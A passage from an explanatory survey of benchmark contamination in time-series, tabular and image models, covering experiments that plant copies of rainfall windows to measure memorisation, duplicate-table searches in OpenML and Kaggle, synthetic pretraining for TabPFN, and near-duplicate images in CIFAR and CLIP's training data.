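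A control model can correct for some of that change. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 120 weekly series of Google search trends, before and after June 2024. Two were language models with that training cutoff, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and their errors rose by about 15% and 12% after it. The other two were time series models that had not trained on the data from either period, and their errors rose by less than 2%. The newer data was therefore not much harder for the time series models, which makes leakage a likely cause of the language models' decline. The language models' training text may have covered the events behind the searches without including the search figures. But the two types of model might also react differently to the same change in the data.

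### How many copies a forecasting model needs

To find out when leakage would have shown up, Yang and colleagues inserted rainfall windows into a training set of 9,890 windows and continued training several released models on it. They inserted each window between 1 and 32 times and made ten passes through the data, so each one appeared 10 to 320 times during training. Some of the inserted windows were exact copies, some were near-duplicates with a correlation of 0.99, and others were blends of the original window with another series.

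The models improved on all rainfall during this training, so the researchers compared the planted windows with 400 unplanted ones. They counted a group of ten planted windows as detectable if the models improved more on at least four of them than on 95% of the unplanted windows, or if the average improvement was significantly larger for the group than for the unplanted windows. The table gives the lowest number of exposures at which a group was detectable.

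| Model | Exact copies | Near-duplicates | Blends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chronos, 46 million parameters | 20 | None | None |
| Chronos, 709 million | 20 | None | None |
| TimesFM, 200 million | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| TimesFM, 500 million | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Lag-Llama | 80 | None | 10, but not at higher doses |
| Moirai, small | None | None | None |

In a second run, the researchers checked two of the models after every pass through the data. Exact copies became detectable after 8 exposures in the larger Chronos model and 9 in the smaller TimesFM model. A single exposure had no detectable effect in either model, but a test with only ten windows could easily have missed a weak effect.

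Chronos's original training gave it far less exposure than this. Its developers cut random stretches from the series and often blended several together. Yang and colleagues estimate that each day of a gauge's record appeared in about 1.2 unblended training samples, and that a given 576-day window had roughly a 1 in 550 chance of appearing whole. This low exposure is consistent with the small gap they found between the two groups of gauges. The thresholds are probably too low for ordinary pretraining, because planted copies made up 19% of the data and the models trained on them last.

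The same experiment gives less reason for confidence in TimesFM. It was the only family that clearly learned from both near-duplicates and blends, and its developers trained it with several passes over their data.

### Why these results can all hold

The bound of about 5% measures something different from the 43% lower error in Madrid and the large gains in Seattle, so the figures need not conflict.

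| Test | What one side had trained on | What the other side had trained on | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Madrid metro | Related series, including the test period | The same series up to the test period | 43% lower error |
| S&P 500 | Seven other indices, including the crash | The same indices up to 2019 | 12% lower error until May 2020 |
| Seattle traffic, large Moirai, medium forecasts | Data from the same dataset | None of that dataset | 61% lower error |
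| Rain gauges, Chronos | The gauge's own record and nearby ones | Only nearby gauges | At most about 5% lower loss |

Both groups in the rain-gauge study had indirect leakage, because Chronos had trained on neighbouring gauges for the same dates and on a reconstruction of past weather that covers the whole area. The median correlation between a comparison window and its best match among the five nearest gauges in the training data was 0.63. Any benefit from training on data from the same storms would therefore apply to both groups and largely cancel out when they are compared. The bound doesn't contradict the Madrid result, because it covers only the added benefit of training on a gauge's own record.

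The retrained Moirai, in contrast, had whole datasets removed from its training data, so it had no earlier data from those roads. Traffic on a given road also follows daily and weekly patterns, so past traffic is more useful for forecasting traffic than past rainfall is for forecasting rain.

Another apparent contradiction is that Moirai did not memorise planted copies, although it had gained so much from leaked traffic data. But Yang and colleagues planted copies only in the small version's training data, and that version had also gained little in Seattle. They couldn't find a learning rate at which the large version trained stably, so they didn't test the version most likely to memorise.

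### Tables from public repositories

A tabular model predicts one column of a table from the others, for example whether a hospital will discharge a patient, given the patient's age, department and medical report. Researchers get most of their tables from a few public repositories, such as OpenML and Kaggle, and use them for both training and testing.

Copies of a table may have different column names or list the columns in a different order, so *FlexTab* (2026) ignored both when it searched about 300,000 pretraining tables for rows that matched its test data. The search found matches for 8 of the 158 test tables. Adding a neural network that estimates how much two tables overlap raised the total to 25, or 16%. The network's estimates were only a starting point, because they implied that almost every test table shared more than half its content with some pretraining table.

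Arazi, Shapira and Reichart (2025) describe TabSTAR, a tabular model for data that includes text. While collecting 350 tables for pretraining, they found many duplicates in OpenML and Kaggle. They also left at least one rival model, TP-BERTa, out of their comparison because it might have trained on the test tables. That is reasonable, but it means TabSTAR's lead on classification tasks is only over the remaining models.

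Arazi and colleagues wanted to both train and test TabSTAR on their 50 benchmark tables, so they made five versions of it. They trained each version on the 350 other tables and 40 of the benchmark tables, then tested it on the remaining 10. They also released several versions so that every dataset has at least one that was not trained on it, and they urge other developers to do the same. This works only if the developers have found all the duplicates. TabSTAR also contains a small language model pretrained on other text, which could have included some of the tables.

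That risk is greater for large language models. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) reviewed five papers that tested language models on public tables and found that none had checked for contamination. One used 169 Kaggle datasets, including several versions of the well-known table of Titanic passengers. Earlier research had shown that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised many popular tables word for word.

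### Training on synthetic tables

TabPFN, a widely used tabular model, uses no real tables in pretraining. Its second version learned from 130 million program-generated datasets. To make predictions for a real table, it takes up to 10,000 rows with their answers as input and predicts the missing answers in other rows, without changing its weights.

Pretraining on synthetic tables keeps a model from memorising real ones at that stage, which is a major advantage. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* concludes that synthetic pretraining avoids contamination "entirely", but developers can still fit the table generator to public benchmarks by adjusting it until the model does well on them. Duplicate rows can also leak answers, because one copy may be among the rows the model reads and the other among those it has to predict.

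Some developers have since gone back to real data. *Real-TabPFN* (2025) describes a version of TabPFN trained further on 71 tables from OpenML and Kaggle. All 29 of its test tables have at most 10,000 rows, so the developers used only larger tables for training. They also compared column names to find tables with a similar structure. The size rule excludes identical files, but not a large table from which someone drew a smaller test table. Comparing column names would reveal that overlap only if nobody had renamed the columns.

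### Near-duplicate images

Two copies of a photograph may have few identical pixels if someone has cropped one or changed its colours. Researchers therefore usually use embeddings to search for near-duplicate images, then inspect the closest pairs.

In *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2020), Barz and Denzler examined CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small images, and found that 3.3% of CIFAR-10's test images and 10% of CIFAR-100's had duplicates in the training set. If a model classified all the duplicated CIFAR-100 images correctly and 75% of the others, its score would be 2.5 points too high. When they replaced the duplicates with new images, error rates rose by roughly a tenth, but the ranking of the models barely changed.

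Both datasets are now mainly of historical interest, but leaked images still affect tests of current models, as Anthropic found with MMMU-Pro.

Similar images that aren't copies raise the same question as related time series. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learns to match images with their captions. It recognised objects in sketches and other unusual pictures much better than models trained on ImageNet, which consists mostly of photographs. But web data contains many sketches, so CLIP may have done better because it trained on pictures like those in the tests.

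Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested whether CLIP performs well because its training data contains images very similar to the test images (*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*). For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and removed every image from CLIP's training data that was even more similar. They then trained CLIP again. Its accuracy fell on some tests but remained high overall, so the closest matches could not explain most of its success.

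Their method removed the sketches that most resembled the test images but left many others. In a 2025 follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues separated natural photographs from drawings, paintings and other renditions. When they trained CLIP on photographs alone, it did much worse on renditions, so much of its earlier success had depended on seeing those styles in training, even though it didn't need near-copies of the test images.
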